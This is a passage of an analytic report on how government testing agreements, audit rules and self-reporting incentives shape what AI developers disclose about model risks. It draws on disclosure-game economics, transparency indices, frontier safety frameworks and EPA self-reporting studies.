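Some agreements might let the developer see the result before deciding whether to publish it. DeMarzo and colleagues study this case for a seller that does not yet know its product's quality. The seller chooses a test in private, and the test sometimes yields no result that others can verify. A seller with a bad result can therefore claim to have none. Buyers learn which test was chosen only if the seller publishes the result.

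The seller chooses the test for which silence about the result would justify the lowest estimate of the product. Suppose buyers expected one test, but silence after a second test would justify a lower estimate. The seller could secretly switch to the second test and publish the result if it was good. If the result was bad, the seller could stay silent and still get the higher estimate that buyers attach to silence after the first test. Sellers would keep switching until there was no other test for which silence would justify a lower estimate.

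This leads to pass marks that are too low. Suppose safety is again spread evenly from 0 to 1 and half of tests yield no verifiable result. A developer would choose a pass mark of 0.41, which is also the public's estimate of a model's safety when its developer discloses nothing. Models that pass have an average safety of 0.71, so the public would greatly overestimate the safety of one at 0.45. A pass mark of 0.62 would inform the public best, reducing the mean squared error of its estimates from 0.066 to 0.061. DeMarzo and colleagues show that a regulator can achieve this by setting a minimum standard, because developers will then choose the lowest mark it allows.

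If sellers already have some idea of their quality, those who believe it is high can stand out by choosing harder tests. The public may therefore learn more from which test a developer chooses than from its agreement to be tested. This is possible only if the public knows what the test involves, but Brundage and colleagues report that access terms for outside assessments are rarely visible.

If a developer can hide even whether it took a test, suspicion of its silence can push it into testing, as in Matthews and Postlewaite's model. *How to Sell Hard Information* (2020) adds that a certifier can exploit this suspicion by keeping its fees low and offering a test with some chance of a high score. The market would then not believe that a silent asset owner had skipped the test.

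### When nobody refuses

Five major developers have signed agreements with CAISI, so signing does not distinguish them. In the example with a test that works 80% of the time, every developer gives up 0.1 to take part, and the government's estimate stays at 0.5. They keep taking part because the government would assume the worst about any developer that stopped. An announcement that one company had left could therefore reveal more than all the signatures did.

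Evidence from online shopping suggests that certification loses value as it becomes common. Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2015), in *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, used eBay UK data to study how a "top rated seller" badge affected demand. The badge raised demand most in categories where few other sellers had one, and it helped sellers with short track records more than established ones. By analogy, an agreement with CAISI should matter more for a little-known developer than for the fifth large company to sign. The analogy is loose because eBay's badge identifies good sellers, while a testing agreement shows only that a company is willing to be tested.

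Even when all developers have signed, they can differ in how early they hand over a model, how much access they allow and which safeguards they remove for the testers. If the government published these details, participation could become informative again.

Fear of retaliation can also produce full participation. Suppose the government's test works 90% of the time and submitting costs 0.1, so that 11% of developers refuse. A penalty of 0.05 for refusing would make everyone agree, but the government's mean squared error would rise from 0.006 to 0.008. Without the penalty, the government could identify the least safe developers quite accurately because they refused. With it, they all submit, but the test doesn't work on a tenth of them, and the government can't distinguish those from other developers. In this example, pressure to agree improves the government's information only if the test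 works almost 99% of the time.

Pressure is more useful when submitting is very burdensome. When that burden is 0.4, 78% of developers would refuse the same test, and forcing them all to take it would cut the government's error from 0.039 to 0.008. A government that wants to threaten developers therefore needs to know why they refuse. Those protecting valuable secrets may have fairly safe models, and the government learns little from their refusal.

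The government can also discourage developers from agreeing to audits by how it treats those that do. If developers come to expect requests like the one to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, they will have more to lose by agreeing, and more of them will refuse unless refusing has worse consequences.

A developer with nothing to hide may still refuse an audit. If it is already trusted, it might decline an easy test to avoid looking insecure, as in models of countersignalling. Marginal Revolution's *When is it bad to disclose good news?* (2006) reproduces an abstract by Rick Harbaugh and Theodore To, who find that someone who withholds good news for this reason can benefit if a third party discloses it or the law requires disclosure.

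Refusing an audit is more suspicious if the developer could have rehearsed the test cheaply. *When to Request Evidence?* (2026) models an agent that can run tests nobody has required and conceal unfavourable results, which it does only if testing is cheap enough. An AI developer that can run a close copy of the government's test on its own computers may already know that it would fail. Keeping part of the test secret would make rehearsal harder, so more developers would agree without knowing how they would do.

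## Mandatory, discretionary and disclosure-triggered audits

A developer that rehearses the government's test may discover before anyone else that its model has a dangerous capability. Suppose that reporting this brings a 30-day delay while officials test the model, and that each day costs the developer $1 million. If the developer says nothing, it launches on time unless an audit finds the capability. It then faces the same delay plus a fine of $70 million, so the penalty for silence is $100 million in all. The developer does better by reporting if

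cost of the delay < chance of detection × penalty for silence.

In this example, it reports only if the chance of detection is above 30%.

The delay in effect penalizes developers for being honest, and a small fine does little to offset this. If the fine were $1 million, the most that California's SB 53 allows per violation, the chance of detection would have to exceed 97% before a developer would report. Delay also costs more for a developer with a close rival. If each day cost $3 million and the fine were again $70 million, the developer would report only if the chance of detection was above 56%. The same rule could therefore lead developers that lose less by waiting to report, while the leading developer does not. The review of up to 30 days under Executive Order 14409 would have this effect if developers felt unable to decline it but could avoid it by hiding what their models can do.

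### What a promise to audit changes

Suppose 20 of 100 developers have found a dangerous capability. An audit costs the government $5 million and always finds such a capability if there is one. Finding one that the developer did not report is worth $50 million to the public.

If all 20 developers with something to hide reported it, a government free to choose would not pay to audit the other 80. But without audits, the 20 would have no reason to report. In equilibrium, about 9 of them stay silent. One in ten silent developers is then hiding something, which is just enough to justify a $5 million audit. The government audits 30% of the silent developers and catches about 3 of the 9. At that rate, developers with something to hide are indifferent between reporting and staying silent.

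If the government instead commits to auditing slightly more than 30% of silent developers, all 20 report. Its 24 audits find nothing, but those 20 developers would not have reported without them. The combined loss from audits and missed dangers falls from $444 million to $120 million.

| Audit rule | Capabilities reported | Audits | Capabilities found only by audit | Capabilities missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
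| No audits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Discretionary audits of silent developers | 11 | 27 | 3 | 6 |
| Binding promise to audit 30% of silent developers | 20 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Mandatory audits of all developers | 20 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Mandatory audits of every developer produce the same disclosure as the binding promise but cost four times as much. Without a fine, they would still find all 20 capabilities, but developers would gain nothing by reporting first. Such audits make more sense when the government cannot impose a large fine, or when it expects to find dangers that developers have missed.

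Cheaper audits increase disclosure under the discretionary rule. If an audit cost $2.5 million, auditing would be worthwhile even if only one in 20 silent developers was hiding something, so only about 4 developers with something to hide would stay silent. The government would still audit 30% of silent developers, because that share depends on what developers stand to lose.

Gerlach (2013), in *Self-Reporting, Investigation, and Evidentiary Standards*, studies a law enforcement authority that cannot commit to how hard it will investigate. In this setting, stronger incentives to self-report come with less investigation, and all violators report only if the authority offers full amnesty. Gerlach also finds that self-reporting schemes are inefficient when the act is very harmful. By that reasoning, a government that cannot commit to audits should not rely on developers to report the most dangerous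 capabilities.

A legislature could commit officials to auditing by fixing the share of models they must audit. An agency's reputation might also be enough. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser argue in *Audits as Signals* (2014) that the commitment problem disappears for an agency that continues to operate, because people use its current audits to predict its future ones. This is less likely to hold for an agency as unsettled as the American testing centre.

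### Lighter treatment for those who report

If the government has the staff to audit only 10% of developers, hiding a dangerous model costs its developer $10 million on average. Reporting it causes a delay that costs $30 million, so no developer reports one. The government audits 10 developers and finds about 2 of the 20 dangerous models.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) proposes that those who report themselves face a sanction equal to, or slightly below, what they could expect to lose by staying silent. In this case, the government could cut the delay after a report to nine days, which would cost the developer $9 million. All 20 developers would then report, and the government would need to audit only 8 of the other 80. Developers with dangerous models would lose almost as much on average as before, so they would have about the same incentive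 to avoid building them.

Kaplow and Shavell prove that adding self-reporting to any enforcement scheme that relies on examinations alone can reduce the cost of enforcement without changing behaviour, because the authority no longer has to examine those who report. People who dislike risk also benefit, because reporting replaces an uncertain penalty with a certain one. In the AI example, self-reporting saves only 2 audits in 10, because most developers have nothing to report. The larger gain is that the government learns about 20 dangerous models instead of 2. Kaplow and Shavell's model gives no value to this knowledge, because the authority in it cares only about deterrence and the cost of examinations.

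Their sanctions are also payments of money, which they assume are no loss to society. A delay loses the developer sales but gives officials time to test, and nine days may be too short for a serious test. The government could instead keep the 30 days and raise the fine for silence to just above $270 million. This fits another of their results, that those who fail to report should face the highest sanction available.

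Neither version works unless the government keeps auditing developers that don't disclose. Auriol, Hjelmeng and Søreide (2023), in *Corporate criminals in a market context*, likewise conclude that leniency for companies that report their own crimes complements independent investigation but cannot replace it. They expect fewer cartels to apply for leniency as competition authorities come to rely on self-reporting, and the data are consistent with this.

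The government could also avoid penalizing disclosure by choosing models to audit at random, regardless of what developers report. If it tests models from 30 of the 100 developers and delays those releases by 30 days, each developer has an expected loss of $9 million from delay, whether or not it reports a danger. A developer with a dangerous model also faces a 30% chance of a fine if it stays silent, so reporting is the better choice even if the fine is only $1 million.

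However, on average only 6 of the 20 reported models would be tested. A government that knew about the other 14 would find it hard to let them launch untested, and developers would foresee this. They would report honestly only if they trusted officials not to act on the reports.

### Learning more by seeing less

Such a promise may be easier to keep if officials never receive the full information. In an example from Whitmeyer's *Bayesian Elicitation* (2020), a head office must decide whether to close a branch that has a two-thirds chance of being viable. The branch manager knows whether it is. The manager wants to buy new equipment only if the branch is viable, but cares more about keeping it open. If head office can see the purchase, the manager of an unviable branch buys the equipment too. Head office then learns nothing, keeps the branch open and is right two-thirds of the time.

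Now suppose head office hears only from an intermediary. If the manager buys the equipment, the intermediary always reports that all is well. If not, the intermediary reports a problem half the time and that all is well the other half. Head office closes the branch whenever it hears of a problem, so a failing branch has an even chance of surviving without the equipment, and its manager can now skip the wasteful purchase. Head office makes the right decision five-sixths of the time.

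The manager's choice resembles a developer's decision to order extra safety work after finding a problem. If officials saw every order and blocked the release, a developer with an unsafe model might never order the work. If an intermediary told officials about only half of the orders, the developer might order it. With the probabilities and payoffs in Whitmeyer's example, the government would identify 10 of 20 unsafe models instead of none. It would also benefit from the safety work itself, which the example doesn't count.

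Whitmeyer proves that the best filter does as well as a binding promise about how to respond if the receiver has only two options and values the sender's choice purely as information. With three options, the best filter can do worse than a promise. For example, a government might want to promise that it will restrict, rather than ban, a model whose developer admits that it is unsafe. But once the government knew the model was unsafe, it would prefer a ban, and no filter can change that preference.

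The filter also affects whether the government should audit before developers disclose. Whitmeyer shows that public information arriving before the sender acts can leave the receiver worse off, because the sender may then reveal less. But with two options and the best filter, early information never hurts the receiver. Whitmeyer also cites two experiments by Blume, Lai and Lim. In one, filtering made senders more truthful, though the information lost in the filter could outweigh the gain. In the other, a mediator made receivers better off.

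A government can also get more information by limiting its own options. *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals* (Su, Kempe and Subramanian, 2021) describes a professor who praises two students equally but says which is stronger once the hiring committee explains that it can interview only one.

In the earlier persuasion example, 30 of 100 models are safe, and the developer's best test passes those 30 along with 30 unsafe ones. Suppose a law lets the government approve at most 40. If the developer kept its test, the government would have to pick 40 of the 60 at random, and about 20 of them would be unsafe. A developer that prefers to have its safe models approved, perhaps because accidents hurt sales, does better with a test that passes the 30 safe models and only 10 unsafe ones. The government then decides correctly on 90 of the 100 models, instead of about 70.

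Su and colleagues prove that with two states and two actions, as here, a tighter limit never hurts the receiver as long as it can still approve every safe model. A tighter limit can hurt the receiver when there are three states. To set a useful limit, the government would also have to know roughly how many models are safe, which is hard to estimate for a new technology.

### When developers don't know how good the auditor is

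In the examples so far, developers know how likely an audit is to find a problem. Kotowski and colleagues study agencies whose ability to find problems is hidden from the companies they audit. Suppose companies owe a pollution charge of 11 if their emissions are high and 5 if they are low, and one company in five has high emissions. A strong agency's audits always reveal a company's true emissions, while a weak agency's audits never do. The agency announces what share of low reports it will audit, and a company caught filing a false report pays the full charge plus a penalty of 6.5.

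If companies know that the agency is strong, it can get them all to report honestly by auditing 48% of low reports. If they think there is a 20% chance that the agency is weak, it has to audit 60%. A weak agency can also get honest reports by announcing the same rule, and because no company cheats, none finds out that the agency's audits are useless.

Higher penalties can make companies less honest in this model. The agency wants revenue, so once the penalty exceeds 6.5, a strong agency gains by auditing less often and collecting penalties from companies that misreport. Weak agencies sometimes copy strong ones, so companies can't tell which kind they face, and some misreport. This result matters less for an AI testing centre that keeps no fines, although its staff might still want to catch misreporting to impress their superiors.

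The share of audits that find a violation does not show how good an agency is. The 24 audits in the earlier example that found nothing would look the same if the testers had been incompetent. Kotowski and colleagues add that a strong agency may spend money on apparently pointless audits, or even on an impressive building, to set itself apart from weak ones. To judge an agency, its overseers may need direct evidence of whether companies comply.

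Secrecy about a government's tests may encourage disclosure if developers believe that the testers are good. The American benchmark for cyber operations is classified, but developers can read in the press how little money the testing centre has, which may make them doubt its ability. Competition authorities face a similar problem when their evidence is weak. A doctoral thesis by Agisilaou (2013) finds that they can still use a cartel's uncertainty to get an earlier confession, and that more generous leniency makes this easier.

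### Models built for AI

Several models of AI regulation describe the effect of rules and inspections on how much care companies take, but none includes a developer that discloses information to a government that can obtain more.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which AI companies must hire private regulators. Each regulator either invests in good vetting, which detects 60% of unsafe companies in the main example, or does no vetting and detects none. Pairs of companies then race to develop a product. Unsafe companies are faster but risk a disaster, and those that the regulator catches must slow down. Some companies are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some are safe only if they see that their regulator vets well.

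The government can pay regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. But some companies behave safely only when vetting is good, so a regulator that vets them well catches none of them and earns no bounty. Good vetting costs the regulator 1 unit and skipping it costs nothing, so regulators stop vetting well and these companies become unsafe again. A discretionary auditor stops checking honest developers for much the same reason.

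Bova and colleagues instead recommend "vigilant" incentives, which pay every regulator unless it fails to detect an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2, a regulator facing companies of the third kind gains 0.2 if it vets well and nothing if it doesn't vet. In simulations where regulators and companies copy their more successful peers, many but not all regulators invest in vetting. The government still needs some testing capacity of its own to find the unsafe companies that regulators miss.

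Bova and colleagues also compare this market of private regulators with direct government regulation. A government with the same detection rate deters more unsafe behaviour, but it also slows companies down when the risk is low enough for speed to be worthwhile. The comparison favours private regulators partly because it assumes that they can stop vetting when it is not worthwhile, while the government always vets thoroughly. Including harm to outsiders strengthens the case for strict incentives.

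*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar race, but two companies can agree to develop safely before it starts. If a company breaks the agreement, its rival or an institution punishes it by slowing it down. Companies that never agreed are not punished.

If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, safe development is better for the two companies together when the risk of disaster is above 33%. Companies choose it without any agreement or punishment only when the risk is above 78%. Punishing all unsafe companies can therefore help between those levels but slows useful work below 33%. Voluntary agreements largely avoid this problem, because when the risk is low most companies refuse them and develop unsafely without being punished. When the risk is intermediate, most companies make agreements and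 keep them. When the risk is high, most develop safely without any agreement. Some companies still agree and then cheat if punishing them also harms the punisher a lot.

A disaster in this model destroys only the gains of the company that took the risk, so the 33% can't be taken as an acceptable level of risk for society. The model also assumes that others can see when a company breaks its agreement, but a government might need an audit to find out.

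*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer of a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The developer can invest in safety first, then the specialist can, and they share revenue that rises with the final level of safety. If they share it equally and face the same costs, the paper's formulas give a final safety level of 0.5 without regulation, with each contributing 0.25.

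If a regulator requires the specialist to reach at least 0.38, the developer can invest nothing and leave the specialist to meet the minimum alone, so final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.38. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum for the specialist lowers safety however the two companies share the revenue, as long as each gets some. Setting minimums for both companies can raise safety instead. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, final safety doubles to 1, and each company's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.25 because each can count on the other to invest more.

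In Tsoy's (2026) *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, which models several competing specialists, minimum safety rules increase investment in safety and do not backfire in this way. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. Strict rules also cut profits in Tsoy's model, which could slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market. The model covers everyday failures such as toxic output or bad advice, but not catastrophic risks. In both models, the regulator can enforce a minimum safety level without having to discover how safe an AI model is, whereas a government would need disclosure or an audit to learn this.

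## What AI developers disclosed as government access grew

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the American testing centre examine their models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, but Amazon and Meta did not. If government testing changes what developers disclose, OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures should have changed differently from the other companies' in the 21 months between those dates. Several research groups scored developers during that time, but none of their studies isolates the effect of government access. The comparison is also rough because the British institute may have tested models from companies that had no American agreement.

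### Transparency before and after the first agreements

The longest series of scores is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023. A company gets one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses, from the sources of its training data to its rules for users. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The 2024 edition came out three months before the first testing agreements, and the 2025 edition, which covers companies' main models as of May 2025, came out after them.

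The table shows five large developers that appear in all three editions. The last two columns give the share of the index's risk indicators that each company satisfied. The earlier figures come from *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023).

| Developer | American testing agreement | Score in 2023 | Score in 2024 | Score in 2025 | Risk indicators, 2023 | Risk indicators, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
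| Anthropic | August 2024 | 36 | 51 | 46 | 29% | 60% |
| OpenAI | August 2024 | 48 | 49 | 35 | 57% | 60% |
| Google | May 2026 | 40 | 47 | 41 | 29% | 20% |
| Amazon | None by May 2026 | 12 | 41 | 39 | 0% | 40% |
| Meta | None by May 2026 | 54 | 60 | 31 | 57% | 20% |

Between 2024 and 2025, the two companies with agreements lost 9.5 points on average and the other three lost 12.3. This small difference reverses if Meta is excluded, because the other two companies without agreements lost only 4 points on average.

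Part of the general fall in scores comes from changes in the index. Only nine indicators have stayed exactly the same since 2023. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also made several indicators harder to meet and scored some companies for the first time, including xAI, which got 14. But seven of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 got lower scores in 2025, and some stopped publishing information they had published before. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 (a document describing a model's abilities, risks and tests) explained how the company detects and bans users who break its rules. Its card for o3, a 2025 model, has much less on this. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

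The rise in 2024 also had a cause unrelated to governments. The researchers asked companies to write their own transparency reports that year, and the companies disclosed new information on about 17 indicators each. Fourteen of the 19 companies they approached in 2024 wrote a report, compared with seven of 23 in 2025. Microsoft was among those that declined. Anthropic let the researchers compile its report and then commented on it. The drop in participation is harder to attribute to the new indicators, and it suggests that companies became less willing to answer outsiders' questions.

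However, most of the index has little to do with government testing. A third of the indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and labour. A company is very unlikely to stop publishing its electricity use because officials tested whether its model could help with biological weapons. If testing leads companies to disclose more or less, the effect should appear mainly in the ten indicators on a model's risks and the measures that reduce them.

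### What developers publish about risks

The companies with agreements did better on risks. In 2023, Anthropic satisfied the same share of the risk indicators as Google, and OpenAI satisfied the same share as Meta. By 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each satisfied 60%, while Google and Meta each satisfied 20%. This is what one would expect if testing led developers to disclose more. In the model of Kartik and colleagues, a developer that loses something by hiding information publishes more when someone else may reveal the truth. The American and British institutes published reports on an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model in late 2024, so the two companies had reason to think that officials might contradict them.

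This evidence is limited. Amazon's score rose 40 percentage points without a testing agreement, more than Anthropic's did with one. The 2025 score used only five risk indicators, so each is worth 20 points. Two of the five concern outside evaluation, and a company can partly satisfy those by naming the organisations that tested its model. A testing agreement may therefore raise the score without the company disclosing anything about the risks themselves.

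Some of the difference is substantive. Wan and colleagues found that only four of 13 companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, IBM and the Israeli company AI21 Labs) evaluated risks before release and published the results at release. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM published evidence on how well their safeguards worked. IBM was the only company to publish enough for outsiders to repeat its risk tests, and no company did so for its safeguard tests.

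The two companies may also have been unusually open to begin with. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments they made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024, using 30 yes-or-no indicators and public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest at 13%.

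One of the 30 indicators is whether the company shares information with the government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic satisfied it, and they did so because of their agreements with the testing centre. Without that indicator, OpenAI scores 83%, and Anthropic and Google each score 79%. So four months after the first agreements, Google kept its other promises about as well as the two companies that had signed. However, only OpenAI and Anthropic documented tests covering all the risk areas named in the commitments.

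Any government can test a model with open weights without asking the developer. If easy outside testing led developers to disclose less, those that release weights should publish less about risks than others. In the 2025 index, the five developers with open weights satisfied 40% of the risk indicators on average, and the eight with closed models satisfied 28%. The whole difference is due to IBM, which satisfied every risk indicator; the other four open developers averaged 25%. The index therefore gives no clear sign that outside testing crowds out disclosure. However, outsiders can test an open model only after its release, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of testing before release.

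Which company is publishing seems to matter more. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, searched the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on the website Hugging Face for words about safety. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of these words, whereas documents from the same developer resembled one another. Counting words does not measure the quality of a disclosure. Still, if disclosure depends largely on company habit, the companies that publish most about risks may simply be the ones that first agreed to government tests.

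### Grades from 2025 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published later evidence in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using information available up to 3 June 2026. The grades cover safety as a whole, but they also depend on disclosure, because the experts worked mainly from public documents and could not always tell poor safety from poor reporting. The highest possible score in 2026 was 4.3. The 2025 figures below are from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

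| Developer | July 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | +0.10 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.58 |

The two companies with agreements throughout the year gained 0.10 on average, and the other five gained 0.06. If xAI is excluded, the other four gained 0.22 on average, so the result again depends on a single company. Companies with low scores also had more room to improve, and the indicators and the panel changed somewhat between editions.

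In July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+ for assessing risks. For sharing information, Anthropic received a B+ and the other two a B−. Google DeepMind had signed its agreement only weeks before the cutoff for evidence, so it earned the same two grades as OpenAI almost entirely without an agreement in place.

xAI's record fits crowding out best. It signed a testing agreement in May 2026, and around the same time, for the first time, it did not return the institute's survey. But the institute had sent the survey on 20 April, before the agreement, and xAI had other reasons to avoid questions. The experts criticised its weak testing and the use of its Grok model to make sexual images of real people, including minors.

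The experts also found gaps common to nearly every company. None had run controlled trials to measure how much its main model would help people cause serious harm. Almost none had its safety evaluations independently reviewed, and some, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, paid their outside testers. Human trials are among the more expensive tests, and in Lukyanov and Safaryan's model, developers may leave expensive testing to governments. But companies without testing agreements had not run the trials either, so cost alone could explain the gap.

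Only OpenAI disclosed how the timing of outside testing compared with its own use of a model. It reported that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. Even a full account of pre-release tests can therefore come too late to inform anyone about risks inside the company.

### The retreat from promises to pause

The clearest change in this period was in what companies promised to do if a model turned out to be dangerous. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, 12 companies published safety frameworks that set out how they would manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion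 would have scored 54%.

The wording of the frameworks also makes them weak signals of safety. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps, including pausing development. An unsafe developer can adopt such wording as easily as a safe one. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, so outsiders would also struggle to show that a company had broken a commitment.

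Developers then weakened some of their promises. In February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the company's commitment to pause on its own if it could not control risks. According to the experts' comments in the index, whether Anthropic would consider a pause now depends on what its competitors are doing. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned promises to pause. OpenAI's revised framework allows the company to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. One of the experts, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, accuses companies of planning to release systems even when they are demonstrably unsafe.

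Bester and colleagues predict that when audits become available, safe developers drop burdensome commitments first and retain those that are easy to keep. At first sight, this is what happened. A promise to pause is about the most burdensome commitment an AI company can make, and companies withdrew it while publishing longer frameworks with more detail on procedures. Anthropic's change came 18 months after its testing agreement.

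The details fit less well. If testing had replaced the promises, companies that the American centre did not test should have kept theirs longest, yet Meta, one of those companies, also retreated from its promises. The audits were also too weak to replace a commitment. The model assumes perfect audits, but the centre's tests are limited and mostly secret, so a safe developer could not rely on them to persuade customers or investors that it was safe. Brundage and colleagues place the best current outside assessments of AI on the lowest of their four levels of assurance, where assessors still rely heavily on what the company tells them.

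Competition explains the retreat more simply. A company that pauses alone loses customers to rivals that do not, and the loss grows as rivals catch up. If the loss becomes large enough, even a safe developer will give up the promise, whether or not anybody audits it. Several of the companies' conditions refer to competitors, which supports this reading. Anthropic and OpenAI have also said they support the option of a pause, provided well-resourced companies in several countries stop together on terms everyone can verify.

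Those conditions also suggest that audits could encourage commitments, because a promise to stop if others stop is worth little unless someone can check whether they have. Government testers might do part of that checking, although the current agreements cover what models can do, not whether companies have halted their training.

### Other reasons for disclosing more or less

Companies have given their own reasons for withholding information. Anthropic's entry in the 2025 transparency index describes the information as proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google argued that details of its training data could help people poison that data, and that figures on computing power could reveal trade secrets or help attackers work out how its models are built. It also cited the lack of a standard method for reporting environmental effects. Among the companies that declined to take part, one said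 it was not an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency did not suit a company selling to businesses, and a third said its staff were too busy.

Wan and colleagues report companies' reasons for withholding safety information, and none is that a government already has it. Companies might not admit to this motive, but the reasons they give are mostly about the drawbacks of publishing. Wan and colleagues add one that companies did not mention, which is that disclosing risks could expose a company to lawsuits. In theory, audits crowd out disclosure when publishing has large drawbacks. A government that wants to avoid this would benefit from finding out which of these drawbacks it can reduce.

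New laws are a strong alternative explanation for what companies did publish. The Future of Life Institute's index links the fuller safety frameworks of 2026 to approaching deadlines in the EU and the United States. Google's latest framework covers harmful manipulation, a risk that the EU's code of practice for AI developers also lists, and Wan and colleagues see this as a sign of the code's influence. Companies that signed the code scored 11 points higher on transparency than those that did not, though the researchers doubt that the code had yet affected how much anyone disclosed.

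Laws can also make promises vaguer, because a company that can be fined for breaking a precise promise has a reason to make a looser one. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a company for breaking its own safety framework. Anthropic removed its promise to pause a month later. The fines are small, however, so this can't have mattered much compared with the risk of falling behind a competitor.

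AI models are becoming more capable, which makes every comparison over time harder to interpret. Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown software flaws, according to the Future of Life Institute. Officials have more reason to test a model like that, and its developer has more to report but also more details that would be dangerous to publish. Government access and developers' disclosures could therefore rise or fall together even if neither affected the other.

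Political pressure may also have led companies that wanted to stay on good terms with the Trump administration to both accept tests and change what they publish. The available scores end too early to show what happened after the government took action against Fable 5 in June 2026, or after it finished its secret testing framework in August.

Companies have also disclosed more when asked by people with no official power. At the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing that met the White House commitment on protecting their models from theft. In the 2025 transparency index, eight of 13 companies disclosed their security measures, partly because university researchers had asked them to. The two groups of companies are not the same, but the researchers' specific request seems to have led companies to publish information that they had not published under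 a general commitment to the White House.

The agreements of May 2026 offer a better test than those of 2024. Google had two years of comparable scores before it signed, and researchers could compare it with Amazon and Meta on a fixed set of risk indicators. But the EU gained the power to fine developers in August 2026, so any change after that date may be due to the law. Researchers also need to know which models the government tested, and companies do not have to disclose this.

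## Evidence from other regulated industries, experiments and simulations

Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models, so researchers cannot separate the effect of government testing from that of other changes by comparing those companies. Researchers who study pollution or banking can compare thousands of firms, so their results come closer to showing cause and effect. However, those firms face different inspections, rules and penalties from AI developers.

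### Polluters that report themselves

Since 1995, the Audit Policy of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered lighter penalties to companies that report their own violations of environmental law. The policy is named after the checks that companies run on themselves. The equivalent of government testing of an AI model is an inspection, which regulators carry out at their own discretion.

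The EPA gives a company 21 days after discovering a violation to disclose it in writing. If the company also corrects the problem, the agency reduces or waives the punitive part of the fine, though the company must still pay back whatever it saved by breaking the rule. Violations that caused serious harm do not qualify.

Inspections seem to encourage disclosure. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if they had recently faced more inspections and enforcement actions. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) found a similar pattern among 630,832 facilities regulated under hazardous-waste law, about a tenth of which had been inspected in the previous five years. In 2001, 325 of the 630,832 disclosed a violation. For an otherwise typical facility, an inspection in the previous five years raised the chance of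 disclosing from about 0.02% to 0.04%. A state law protecting disclosers from civil fines raised it by about as much.

Part of this pattern may instead arise because inspectors go where they expect to find violations, and a facility with no violations has nothing to disclose. Stafford accounted for each facility's type and past violations, but warns that the results on disclosure are hard to interpret without a model of who breaks the rules.

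*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* finds no evidence that inspections and enforcement increase disclosure. It compares 551 companies that used the Audit Policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 whose violations were discovered in other ways. But if inspectors caught many of the second group, that group had more inspections than usual, which would hide any effect of inspections on disclosure. Stafford avoids this problem by using all regulated facilities as the comparison group.

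These findings apply to AI only in part. Inspectors visited 3% of the hazardous-waste facilities in 2001, so a visit could change a manager's estimate of the risk of getting caught. The five AI developers with American testing agreements already expect officials' attention, so one more test may change little. A factory manager can look up whether a missing label or an unreported emission breaks the law. Few rules define an unsafe AI model so exactly, which leaves a developer more room to decide that it has nothing to report.

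### What companies gain by confessing

Stafford estimates that disclosing a violation cut a facility's chance of inspection in the following year by about four-fifths on average. Facilities that disclose might differ from others in ways that also affect inspections, so Stafford used the state laws that protect disclosers from fines. These laws make disclosure more attractive but give inspectors no reason to stay away. The size of the effect is still uncertain because, at the average inspection rate of 3%, inspectors would have visited only about ten of the 325 disclosing facilities in a year.

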